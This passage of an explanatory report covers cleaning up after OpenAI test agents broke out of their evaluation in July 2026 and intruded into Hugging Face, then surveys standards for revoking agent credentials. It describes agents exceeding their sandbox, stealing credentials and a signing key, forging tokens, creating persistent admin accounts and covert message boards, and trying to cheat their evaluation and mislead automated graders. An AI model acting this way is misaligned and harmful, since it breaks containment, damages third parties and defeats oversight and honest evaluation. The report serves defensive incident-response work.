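Mandiant's clients are not a random sample either, because its figures leave out companies that try to remove an intruder themselves, whether or not they succeed. The training organisation SANS cautions that reports like Mandiant's reflect the firm that wrote them and may not match what other organisations experience.

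Published cases can't show how often eradication fails, because neither the number of failed attempts nor the total number of attempts is known. Suppose organisations make 1,000 attempts and 100 fail, a true failure rate of 10 percent. If 30 of the failures become public because the intruder returns and does visible damage, along with 45 of the successes, the failure rate among published cases would be 40 percent (30 of 75). If most of the intruders who kept access stayed quiet and only three failures became public, it would be about 6 percent (3 of 48).

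The result also depends on how long people wait before counting. The tokens in the Gainsight case were at least two years old when someone used them, so a count made in 2024 would have found nothing wrong. Even with complete records, people would have to agree on what to count. The Trivy intruder returned on 19 March and again on 22 March, perhaps with credentials stolen during the first return. This could count as two failed evictions or as one unfinished eviction.

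## Cleaning up after AI agents at Hugging Face and OpenAI, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by using software tools, and OpenAI had many working at once. Nobody directed the intrusion, but the agents left behind much the same kinds of access as human intruders do, including copied secrets, new accounts and a stolen signing key. Some of this access was in OpenAI's own research systems, so both companies had to clean up.

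Responders at both companies could read the intruders' own records, which most victims in earlier cases could not. OpenAI ran the agents and had logs of their reasoning and actions. Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine the agents had used as a base, according to its technical timeline of 27 July, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes. By matching those logs with its own, the company reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July.

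### What the agents took from Hugging Face

According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the agents collected production database passwords, a private key for Hugging Face's code repositories, a cloud service account key, three types of token for the staff messaging platform and dozens of keys for other companies' services.

The agents probably stole more than 136 keys. According to Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), that figure counts only the production keys in a single secret object, a record in which a cluster of machines stores confidential values. The agents took other credentials elsewhere. A single read of the object exposed all 136 keys, but Hugging Face had to replace each one separately at the service that accepted it.

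Accounts disagree about what another figure, 181, refers to. The agents had stolen a key for enrolling machines in Hugging Face's virtual private network (VPN), which lets machines in different places communicate as if on one internal network. Intelliway counts 181 enrolments over the whole campaign, each with a random machine name and a new address. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* describes 181 enrolled devices that the agents reached. Intelliway's version is more plausible because OpenAI reports that agents enrolled an outside machine in the VPN. A few short-lived machines that enrolled again each time they started would also produce many enrolment records.

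If 181 is the number of enrolments, responders had to delete 181 records, perhaps for only a handful of machines. If it is the number of devices the agents reached, responders had to examine each one. In either case, they had to invalidate the enrolment key first so that the agents could not enrol again. Machines already enrolled would normally have their own credentials, which responders had to remove separately.

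The agents also copied a signing key from Hugging Face's production systems and forged tokens with it, much as the SolarWinds intruders had. OpenAI reports that one agent used a forged token to download a private 731 MB file from a user's account. Hugging Face therefore had to replace the key as well as revoke the stolen tokens.

Access could also have survived in code. On 13 July an agent changed one of Hugging Face's private repositories, proposed merging the change and triggered an automated pipeline. According to OpenAI, the proposal was closed and its branch deleted before anything reached production. noze reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes to its code or workflows, and that its published packages matched the expected versions. The two accounts are compatible if the review describes the code that remained after the deletion.

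### Rotation and rebuilding at Hugging Face

The agents' last known action at Hugging Face was at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team had cut their network access. Three days later, Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had removed the intruder's foothold from the affected clusters, rebuilt the compromised nodes (the machines that make up a cluster) and rotated the affected credentials and tokens. It had also begun rotating secrets more broadly as a precaution.

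So "eradicated" referred to the foothold in the clusters, while the broader rotation was still in progress. That rotation was worth doing because Hugging Face could not be sure it had a full list of the stolen credentials. The agents had encoded much of what they sent out, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only 25 percent of the stolen secrets that Hugging Face found after working out the encoding. Even the larger count may be too low, because Hugging Face deciphered most but not all of the agents' encrypted material.

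Hugging Face used language models to go through the logs and list every credential the agents had touched. It estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused because the logs were full of attack commands, so the company ran an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on its own machines. This also avoided sending another company the credentials in the logs, some of which might still have worked.

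One stolen credential belonged to a connector that several internal clusters shared. A configuration mistake gave anyone holding it administrator rights across those clusters. A replacement credential would have the same excessive rights unless someone also corrected the configuration. Hugging Face's disclosure mentions stricter controls on its clusters but doesn't go into that much detail.

How much the company rebuilt is less certain. iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise* reports that Hugging Face rotated every credential and rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images. iTnews was summarising the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), an early review by a group of corporate security chiefs. SANS repeats the figure and attributes it to Hugging Face, but Hugging Face mentioned only the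 compromised nodes in its disclosure and gave no proportion. It is also unclear whether the third refers to machines, clusters or something else.

The reason given for the large rebuild is believable. The agents had scattered harmless code from their test exercises around the network, and it closely resembled rootkits, malicious programs that hide an intruder's presence. Whenever responders could not tell the difference, they rebuilt the machine. CISA had told agencies to take a similar approach to unexplained credentials after SolarWinds. The drawback is that responders rebuild some clean machines, and the agents' leftover code seems to have made that number unusually high here.

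### OpenAI's first clean-up, 5 and 6 July

OpenAI had removed agents from one of its own systems before they reached Hugging Face. The system was Artifactory, JFrog's program for storing software packages, which OpenAI ran so that agents could install software without using the internet directly. On 26 June, agents obtained administrator rights on it and created two administrator accounts. They later installed plug-ins that let them keep running commands on the server. They also used the server as a message board to exchange requests, files and credentials.

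A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents were so active that the server failed late on 4 July. The next day responders found unauthorised repositories, an unauthorised account and the plug-ins. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July.

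Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server at 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours later. OpenAI attributes this to a separate, previously unknown flaw and does not report that any of the old accounts or plug-ins survived. The rebuild had apparently removed them, and the agents then broke in again. Unusually for the target of an intrusion, OpenAI also controlled whether the intruders were running. It had restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, before its incident response leaders understood the significance of the message board.

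Agents set up a new message board on 8 July. The model they ran on had been trained while the earlier board and the earlier route to the internet existed, and OpenAI later found that training had rewarded some models for using improvised channels like these. Behavior that a model learns in training remains even after rebuilding a server removes the accounts and files.

### A signing key that later agents inherited

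On 13 July agents stole the key that the rebuilt Artifactory used to sign its tokens and used it to forge an administrator token. Earlier activity of this kind had left encrypted key material, the means to decrypt it and code for forging tokens in part of the server's storage. Anyone who could reach the server could read that part without signing in.

Agents in a separate evaluation found these files on 19 July. These agents ran on a different model from the one that did most of the work at Hugging Face. They decrypted the key and made a new administrator token, which Artifactory accepted. OpenAI points out that the agents did not need to keep a program running on the server, because they could generate new administrator credentials at any time.

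This was inherited access, not a failed eviction, because nobody had tried to remove it before OpenAI's main clean-up began later on 19 July. OpenAI's earlier clean-up, on 5 and 6 July, took place before the key was stolen. OpenAI does not report that the earlier agents meant others to find the files.

Stopping the agents that stole the key would not have helped, because the files were still there for any other agent to use, including one running a different model. OpenAI therefore had to make the key itself useless. In terms of the delegation graph, H has to include everything any of the agents had held, whichever model or evaluation they came from.

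The agents' access grew quickly after OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July.

| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises an alert | 0 minutes |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud store | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account in Artifactory | 4 hours 45 minutes |
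| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the evaluation | 5 hours 34 minutes |

The 956 secrets included credentials for the same monitoring tool. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI started revoking affected credentials that day. OpenAI does not say in its report how many of the 956 it replaced, the number an outsider would most want for judging this part of the clean-up.

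### Removing what the agents had created at OpenAI

In the first hours of 20 July, responders stopped six pods (the units in which a cluster runs programs) that the agents had created, removed 22 agent-created administrator accounts and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for their message board. Some pods the agents created that month could access the underlying machine's files, so anything running inside them could also tamper with the machine. The responders also blocked the route agents had used to steal the signing key and another they had used to become cluster administrators.

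Administrator accounts are among the easier forms of access to find, since a server can list everyone who holds the role. Few people should be administrators on a package server, so an unwanted one is usually easier to recognise than a strange application in a large company's cloud tenant. Forged tokens don't appear on any such list, so the old signing key had to stop working too.

At 00:55 on 20 July, responders deleted the administrator account that an agent had created the day before. They had already begun stopping the agents that could have created a replacement account.

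Each kind of leftover access needed its own remedy.

| What the agents had left or obtained | What makes it useless |
|---|---|
| Administrator accounts | Deleting them once agents can't create more |
| Pods with access to the machines beneath them | Stopping the pods and rebuilding those machines |
| Credentials on the message board | Replacing each credential with the service that accepts it |
| Copies of the signing key | Making Artifactory reject tokens signed with that key |
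| Artifactory access tokens valid for one year | Revoking them or retiring the server that accepts them |

Agents had obtained the one-year tokens on 9 July. They later failed to use the tokens to gain administrator rights, but the tokens could have outlasted the evaluation by almost a year. Similarly, disabling the message board stopped agents from reading credentials there but did not affect any copies they had already made.

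Besides removing individual items, OpenAI reinstalled the worker machines it knew were compromised and began fully rebuilding the affected cluster, its managed cluster service, the database and the storage. It blocked research workloads from reaching Artifactory and later removed Artifactory from that research environment. After that, the stolen copies of the signing key and the one-year tokens no longer gave access to anything there, unless OpenAI used the same key on another server.

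### Shutting down the models

By 23 July, OpenAI staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of internal research models behind the agents, and the company had locked down the models' weights, the files that contain what a model has learned. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible and of others derived from it. On 29 July it found another checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family and shut that down too.

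OpenAI describes the last checkpoint as "low-traffic" and reports no harm from it, but it was running six days after staff had reported the shutdown complete. A little-used checkpoint is easy to overlook, much like the four credentials Cloudflare missed because staff believed nobody was using them. A large AI laboratory may have many saved versions of a model in different places, and a search for the busy ones would miss the rest.

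OpenAI then moved the affected checkpoints to restricted storage, removed copies from their original locations and began rekeying them, which presumably means encrypting them with new keys. These steps make it harder to restart the same model by accident.

The shutdowns covered the internal research models. OpenAI does not list GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that also took part in the Hugging Face intrusion, among the models it shut down. OpenAI sells that model with safeguards that were absent in the tests, and found in preliminary experiments that its production instructions and tools greatly reduced attempts to break into other systems. That may be a good reason to keep offering the model, but the safeguards do not revoke credentials the agents had already copied.

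### Two investigations, one set of credentials

Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, according to OpenAI's own report, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. Willison dates this contact to 16 July. When OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, nothing connected it with Hugging Face.

The connection between the two companies' incidents emerged when OpenAI tried to have credentials revoked. The agents had stored files in an account at an outside service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from that account. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already rotated two of them in response to an intrusion into its own systems.

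A matching credential is strong evidence because it is specific to one system and unlikely to turn up in unrelated incidents, though it is not quite proof, since two intruders can steal the same secret. But Hugging Face had also found the Organization 1 account and the internet name of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its investigation. The three matches made it very likely that the companies were investigating the same agents.

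The exchange also provided a small outside test of Hugging Face's clean-up. OpenAI's responders had found credentials in an intruder's store, and at least two no longer worked. Willison describes them all as already revoked, but OpenAI's report confirms this for only two and does not give the total found. More tests of this kind would be useful, because an organisation checking its own credential rotation can test only the credentials it has thought of.

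OpenAI's public report of 21 July came eight days after the agents' last known action at Hugging Face. During that time, Hugging Face had to decide which credentials to rotate without access to OpenAI's records. Credentials agents had posted on OpenAI's message board stayed there until responders disabled the board on 20 July, so later agents might have tried them. Neither company has reported that agents entered Hugging Face's systems again in that week. That could be because the rotation worked, or because the agents had already reached their goal.

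### Accounts that OpenAI could not revoke

OpenAI could stop its agents but could not cancel their access at other organisations. Some of that access relied on credentials that their owners had already exposed on the internet, so anyone else who found them could use them too.

| Access the agents used | Who could remove it |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face's production credentials | Hugging Face, together with its cloud and software suppliers |
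| 14 Hugging Face users' tokens | The users or Hugging Face |
| The storage account at Organization 1 | The account's owner or Organization 1 |
| A customer's application at Modal, a cloud company | The customer or Modal |

At Organization 1, OpenAI arranged to preserve the agents' files and remove the ones that were public. Removing files does not change the account's credential, which had been public before the agents found it. OpenAI found no sign that its agents had affected Organization 1 beyond that one account, but it did not say whether the account's owner had replaced the credential.

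The application at Modal did not require users to sign in, so there was no password to reset. Agents gained full control of the customer's container, the isolated environment running the application, and used it as a base for the intrusion into Hugging Face. Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised. The customer still needed to rebuild the container and restrict who could use the application, and Hugging Face had to remove the container from the VPN, because neither company's fix would have solved the other's problem.

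The 14 user tokens came from a public dataset, and agents had posted them on OpenAI's message board on 10 July. In its disclosure, Hugging Face recommended that users rotate any access tokens as a precaution. A general recommendation reaches users who haven't been identified as victims, but it protects only those who act on it. Hugging Face issued the tokens, so it could revoke them itself once it knew which ones the agents held.

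Earlier, in May, agents doing unrelated research had used exposed tokens to set up two small programs on Hugging Face that relayed the agents' internet traffic. OpenAI has no evidence that the programs played a part in the July intrusion. Its report does not mention who removed them or when.

The agents sent results through public text-sharing sites, public Hugging Face datasets and services that record web requests, and copies of the data may also remain there. According to noze, the agents used more than a hundred single-use addresses at one request-recording service. Replacing the stolen secrets makes the copied ones useless, but any private data in the same files would still be exposed.

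### How far the evidence goes

The published record is unusually detailed for such a recent event. breached.company counts four accounts published between 21 July and 26 August, and says they agree on the forensic findings. They come from OpenAI, Hugging Face, JFrog, and a joint investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. METR and Redwood worked on site and took no payment.

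breached.company calls all four accounts independent, which is an overstatement. OpenAI and Hugging Face each reported on their own clean-up, and JFrog makes the program that the agents broke into. METR and Redwood are the most independent of the four, but OpenAI asked them to assess how the models behaved, not whether all the agents' access is gone. OpenAI also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but its report does not claim that CrowdStrike confirmed complete removal.

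Hugging Face also hired outside forensic specialists. When noze reviewed the company's timeline, it still considered independent confirmation from an outside forensic team an open question.

The evidence therefore shows what the agents did much more clearly than whether every credential and machine was dealt with. Hugging Face announced in July that it had begun its broader credential rotation, and OpenAI reported in August that it had started a full rebuild and begun rekeying the models. Both had good reason to announce this work before finishing it, but their statements can't establish that they completed it.

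Hugging Face believes the agents were trying throughout to cheat in their evaluation by stealing the answers. It found no evidence that they accessed customer content other than five datasets, which appeared to contain test challenges and solutions. OpenAI similarly concluded that the agents were trying to solve their assigned tasks. Neither company found evidence that the agents sought lasting access for its own sake.

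The agents created access that could last, such as administrator accounts, one-year tokens and programs that restarted themselves. noze's breakdown of the timeline labels the last day "exfiltration, persistence, cleanup". But an agent can create a lasting account because it is useful for the next step, with no plan to return months later. Responders have to delete any such account they find, whatever the agent's purpose.

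Whether an intruder wants to stay matters more for access that responders haven't found. The agents left credentials on a message board, files in a public account and logs on a machine that Hugging Face could get into. OpenAI found that some models tried to tamper with their outputs and message logs to mislead automated graders, but it saw little sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers. An intruder that wanted to stay would have had more reason to hide or delete those records, which would have made it much harder for responders to work out what to revoke.

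## Proposals for revoking what AI agents pass on, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI could stop its own agents in July 2026, but removing the access they had created took separate work, some of it by other companies. Designers of identity systems had anticipated part of this problem. In October 2025, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (OpenID Foundation, 2025), a paper by Tobin South and colleagues, described revocation as "largely unsolved" once agents pass their authority on.

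An agent with a large task often gives parts of it to subagents, which are other agents it starts or calls on. Each subagent needs permission for its part and may pass some of that permission on again. According to the paper, existing methods work well when one agent uses several tools inside one organisation, but badly when agents delegate to each other, continue long after the user's request, or deal with outside services.

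### Standards and drafts

Some parts of a solution are published standards that are not specific to agents. They include the OAuth revocation standard of 2013, Shared Signals, Token Exchange and SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management). Shared Signals lets organisations notify each other of revocations. Token Exchange lets a program trade one token for another, such as a narrower one for a subagent. SCIM lets one system create and delete accounts in others.

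Many of the proposals for agents are drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and it expires after six months unless someone updates it. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) has advanced further than most. An IETF working group adopted the draft and by September had replaced it with its own version. The group has agreed to work on the text but has not approved it as a standard.

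The July version from the IETF (2026) applies existing standards to agents and defines no new protocols. According to a summary by API Evangelist, a site about programming interfaces, the draft lets participants subscribe to Shared Signals and requires them to stop using stored tokens when they receive a revocation. A service could therefore follow the draft without subscribing and might never receive the revocation.

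In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys, in the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The paper recommends no method, but they plan to write a practical guide. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the programme entry for a talk he is due to give on 10 November.

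### Tokens that expire soon

The simplest mechanism is to give an agent short-lived tokens. Once the operator (the organisation running the agent) revokes the agent, it can't get another token and loses access when its current one expires.

This works only if services check the expiry time and the agent has not used the token to obtain something that lasts longer. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, give the example of a job that requires a valid token when an agent schedules it but not when it runs.

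The OpenID Foundation considers time limits poorly suited to fast agents and suggests also limiting how many operations a credential allows. An agent that makes ten requests a second could make 36,000 with a one-hour token, but a limit of 50 would stop it after five seconds. The foundation argues that such a limit makes the possible damage predictable, but it reports no test, and operations differ greatly in how much damage they can do. At Hugging Face, a single read exposed 136 production keys, so even a limit of one operation would not have prevented the exposure.

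### Tokens that record the chain

A token can also list everyone who passed the authority on. At first it lists the user who delegated the authority and the agent that received it. When the agent needs a subagent, it can use Token Exchange to request a narrower token from the identity provider. Some other token formats let the agent add restrictions itself, without contacting the provider. The service that finally receives the request checks the chain of delegation back to the user.

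Hassan (2026), in *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents*, proposes sending the whole delegation chain with each request. Each link may only narrow the permissions of the one before it and may not outlast it. The service checks every link and rejects the request if any link breaks these rules. Another IETF draft also prevents a child agent's credentials from outlasting its parent's. According to a March 2026 IETF draft, Token Exchange alone does not define how to keep a verifiable record across several handovers. The draft proposes a way to add one. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes AIP, a related protocol in which a signed credential ties the agent's authority to specific calls.

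A record of the chain shows a service where the authority came from, but not whether someone has since revoked it. The OpenID Foundation sees no clear and immediate way to pass a revocation down to agents further along the chain if they created their own tokens without contacting the provider. Services could check every request with the provider. In *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, a draft that sets out requirements without choosing a mechanism, Reece (2026) objects that this would be slow and would make one company's service depend on another company's servers. It would also show the agent's home organisation every time and place the agent was working.

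Reece would instead have services keep a local copy of the revocation records and refuse requests when the copy is too old. Suppose a service updates its copy every five minutes and refuses requests when the copy is more than 15 minutes old. A revoked agent could keep working for up to five minutes, or up to 15 if updates fail. After 15 minutes without an update, the service would refuse legitimate agents too.

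These methods also assume that the agent has no other way to reach the same data. An agent that holds the user's own password can act without presenting a chain. Reece calls such access "ambient authority" and leaves its removal to whoever builds the agent's environment.

### Cascading revocation between agents

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, apply a rule like the one database researchers devised in 1976 to agents that belong to different organisations. If agents A and B both delegate to agent C and A withdraws, C keeps working because B still authorises it. The agents that should lose authority when someone withdraws a delegation e are

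T = reach(G) \ reach(G − e).

Here G is the graph of delegations between agents, and reach(G) is the set of agents that a trusted starting point authorises, directly or through others. T therefore contains the agents for which every path from a starting point included e.

In one proposal, the organisation responsible for the delegating agent signs each delegation, and the recipient's organisation signs a record of accepting it. To revoke a delegation, the delegating agent's organisation signs a notice naming it. Any service that has the notice and the signed records can work out who has lost authority without asking a central server.

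Liu and colleagues tested the rule on workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for combining agents. They withdrew 1,960 delegations and compared five methods. Rechecking every credential against the complete graph always gave the correct result, but each service would need a copy of that graph. Another method, which revoked everything the recipient held, cut off the shared agent in every case where another agent still authorised it. The table gives the results for the other three methods.

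| Method | Exactly right | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| The VERA rule | 100% | None |
| Revoke the recipient and everything below it | 35.7% | Cut off the shared agent in all 320 cases where another agent still authorised it |
| Revoke only within one organisation | 49.0% | Missed agents in all 880 cases where the revocation should have reached another organisation |

The VERA rule scores 100 percent by definition, because the test uses the same rule to define the right answer. The other two rows are more informative because they show how badly simpler methods can fail. The researchers designed the workflows themselves and ran each of 25 combinations of task and input 20 times, so the percentages don't show how often real systems would make these mistakes.

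Incident responders often revoke many delegations at once, and the effects then have to be calculated together. If A and B have both delegated authority to C, C loses it only when both withdraw. A system that calculated the effect of each withdrawal separately and combined the results would leave C authorized. In randomly generated graphs, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21 percent of cases. Calculating the correct result for 2,000 agents took about two milliseconds, and checking the signed proof took less than half a second.

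Liu and colleagues rely on another system to deliver revocation notices and assume that organisations do not sign contradictory records. Their rule also suits an ordinary withdrawal better than an intrusion. If C has misbehaved, B's delegation to C is a reason to worry about B, and the operator should revoke every delegation to C together. The researchers accept that revoking a whole agent is appropriate in cases such as a stolen key.

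### Work already handed to other services

An operator can revoke every agent and still see new actions taken on their behalf. In an example from Zhu and Wang, an agent puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The operator cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the agent's process end. A worker elsewhere can still pick up the message and complete the reservation. Two common agent protocols, the Model Context Protocol and A2A, treat cancellation as a request and do not guarantee that all work has stopped.

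Zhu and Wang propose a procedure in four steps:

1. The operator records a cut-off, after which nobody can issue new permissions under the old authority.
2. Each service sets up a "fence", which rejects any later action that relies on that authority, even one the agent had already scheduled.
3. Each service reports what it accepted before the fence went up and what it passed to other services.
4. A separate program compares the reports and decides that the old authority is finished, that it is not finished, or that the evidence is insufficient.

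If a service offers no way to inspect or block the agent's work, the result is always the third answer, however long the operator waits. The procedure can't reverse an action that a service completed before it was fenced.

The researchers ran 17 scenarios on their own software, and all came out as predicted. When the operator only cancelled the task, the late action succeeded in both trials. It also succeeded in the one trial that had a cut-off but no fence. With a cut-off and a fence in place, the service rejected the late action in both trials. No outside provider took part, so the test supports the procedure's logic but doesn't show that a cloud company would set up a fence for someone else's agent.

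### Microsoft's register of agents

Entra Agent ID, part of Microsoft's identity service, gives each registered agent an identity based on a template called a blueprint. In Microsoft's example, a company has separate sales assistants for North America, South America and other markets, all made from one blueprint. An administrator can disable all the assistants at once or remove a permission from all of them.

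Microsoft says the agents' credentials belong to the blueprint. *Exploring the Microsoft Graph data model*, an analysis by the security company Semperis, adds that agent identities have no passwords or certificates of their own, and that Entra rejects attempts to add one. An intruder therefore can't hide an extra secret on a single agent, as the SolarWinds intruders did with ordinary applications. But the blueprint becomes a more valuable target, because an intruder who added a secret there could presumably get tokens for every agent made from it.

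According to Microsoft, disabling an agent's identity stops the agent from signing in or receiving new tokens but keeps the identity's record. Tokens the agent already holds may work until they expire. Administrators can also use an access policy to block sign-ins for whole groups of agents, but the policy does not prevent anyone from creating new agent identities.

Microsoft says that deleting a blueprint also starts a clean-up of its agents and any user accounts paired with them. The first stage is a soft deletion, which an administrator can undo. An intruder who still had administrator rights could presumably undo it too.

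Microsoft also lets administrators list the agents made from a blueprint, see who is responsible for them and read their sign-in logs. This makes a search much easier if someone registered the agents. This account is based on descriptions of the product's functions rather than independent tests.

The OpenID Foundation recommends a similar approach across several systems. The operator deletes the agent's central identity with SCIM and then uses Shared Signals to tell every connected service to remove it. The foundation warns that revoking credentials alone can leave the agent's registration in place for someone to use later. SCIM is a published standard, but its extension for agents was still experimental when the foundation wrote its paper.

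### An agent revoked at 12:30

Suppose an operator gives an agent a one-hour token at 12:00. At 12:20 the agent starts a subagent, which receives its own one-hour token and can't renew it. By then the agent has also created a cloud key, copied a database password and opened an account at an outside service. The operator revokes the agent at 12:30. This only stops the agent from getting new tokens.

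| What remains | When it stops | What could stop it sooner, or at all |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's token | 13:00 | A service that acts on revocation messages, perhaps by 12:45 |
| The subagent's token | 13:20 | A rule that it can't outlast the agent's token, which gives 13:00, or cascading revocation, perhaps within minutes |
| The cloud key | When someone deletes it | A separate deletion at the cloud provider |
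| The database password | When someone changes it | A new password from the database's owner |
| The outside account | When someone closes it | The outside service, or whoever controls the email address on the account |

The operator should stop the subagent before deleting the cloud key, because the subagent might be able to create another key until 13:20. If the subagent runs on the operator's own machines, the operator can shut it down at once. If another company runs it, the operator has to ask that company to stop it or wait. The deleted key may also keep working for a few seconds to more than 20 minutes, depending on the provider.

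To deal with the password, the operator first has to find out that the agent copied it. The outside account is harder to deal with. SCIM and Shared Signals can help if the outside service accepts the operator's sign-ins, but not if the agent signed up with its own password. If the agent used a company email address, the operator can reset the password and close the account. Otherwise, the operator has to persuade the service to close an account that may have no visible connection to the company.

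VERA would identify the subagent, but its graph contains only agents, so it would not show the key, the password or the account. Zhu and Wang do include credentials and scheduled jobs, as long as someone has registered them.

Some of this access is easier to prevent than to revoke. In a July 2026 draft, Sweeney proposes wrapping OAuth tokens so that agents can use them without seeing them. If the operator had handled the database password the same way, the agent would have had nothing to copy. An agent without permission to create cloud keys also can't leave one behind.

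### Agents compared with human intruders

An operator can shut down agents on its own computers, which stops them from recreating access during the clean-up. The responders to SolarWinds could not do this to the Russian intelligence service. Zhu and Wang object that ending a process does not show that its queued jobs and credentials are gone. They are right, but a queued job usually does only what the agent set it up to do. Unless it starts another agent, it won't create new access when its existing access is revoked.

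Operators also decide in advance what an agent may do, whereas an intruder can do whatever the stolen account allows. The OpenID Foundation recommends giving agents as little access as possible and narrowing it at each handover. Booth and colleagues ask how an operator can do this when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need. The foundation proposes approving routine requests automatically and sending unusual ones to a person. This does not solve Reece's problem of ambient authority. The agents in the July intrusions used many credentials that nobody had meant to give them, and narrower official permissions would not have limited what those credentials gave access to.

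Full logs may be the operator's biggest advantage. Victims of SolarWinds often couldn't tell which messages an intruder had read, while an operator can record every file an agent opens and replace the secrets in those files. South and colleagues point out that services today often log an agent's actions as if the user had performed them, a problem that tokens naming both the user and the agent would correct. But logs alone don't stop an agent. At OpenAI, agents were still reading secrets more than two hours after the alert on 19 July. Reece notes that when an agent works across several companies, none of them sees the whole chain.

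The OpenID Foundation gives the clearest reason to expect agents to be harder to deal with than people: a compromised agent has a person's authority and a machine's speed. The foundation expects that people asked to approve every action would soon approve requests without reading them. An agent that created ten credentials a minute would have 600 after an hour, and checking them at two minutes each would take a reviewer 20 hours. But defenders can automate too. A program can revoke all 600 at once if the system recorded which agent created them, and language models can speed up the search of the logs, as they did at Hugging Face. An agent's speed is a much greater problem when no system recorded the access it created.

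A copied password works for anyone who has it, so stopping the agent helps only if the agent had the only copy. The July agents had posted credentials on message boards and in an outside account. Wrapped credentials would reduce this risk by keeping the secret away from the agent, but they can't protect a password left in a file the agent can read.

Outside accounts have received the least attention. Booth and colleagues limit NIST's first project to agents inside organisations, where operators have more control, and leave untrusted outside agents for later. An operator can try to prevent outside accounts by restricting internet access, but OpenAI's agents got around such restrictions. The outside organisation can also act without waiting for the operator, as Hugging Face did in July.
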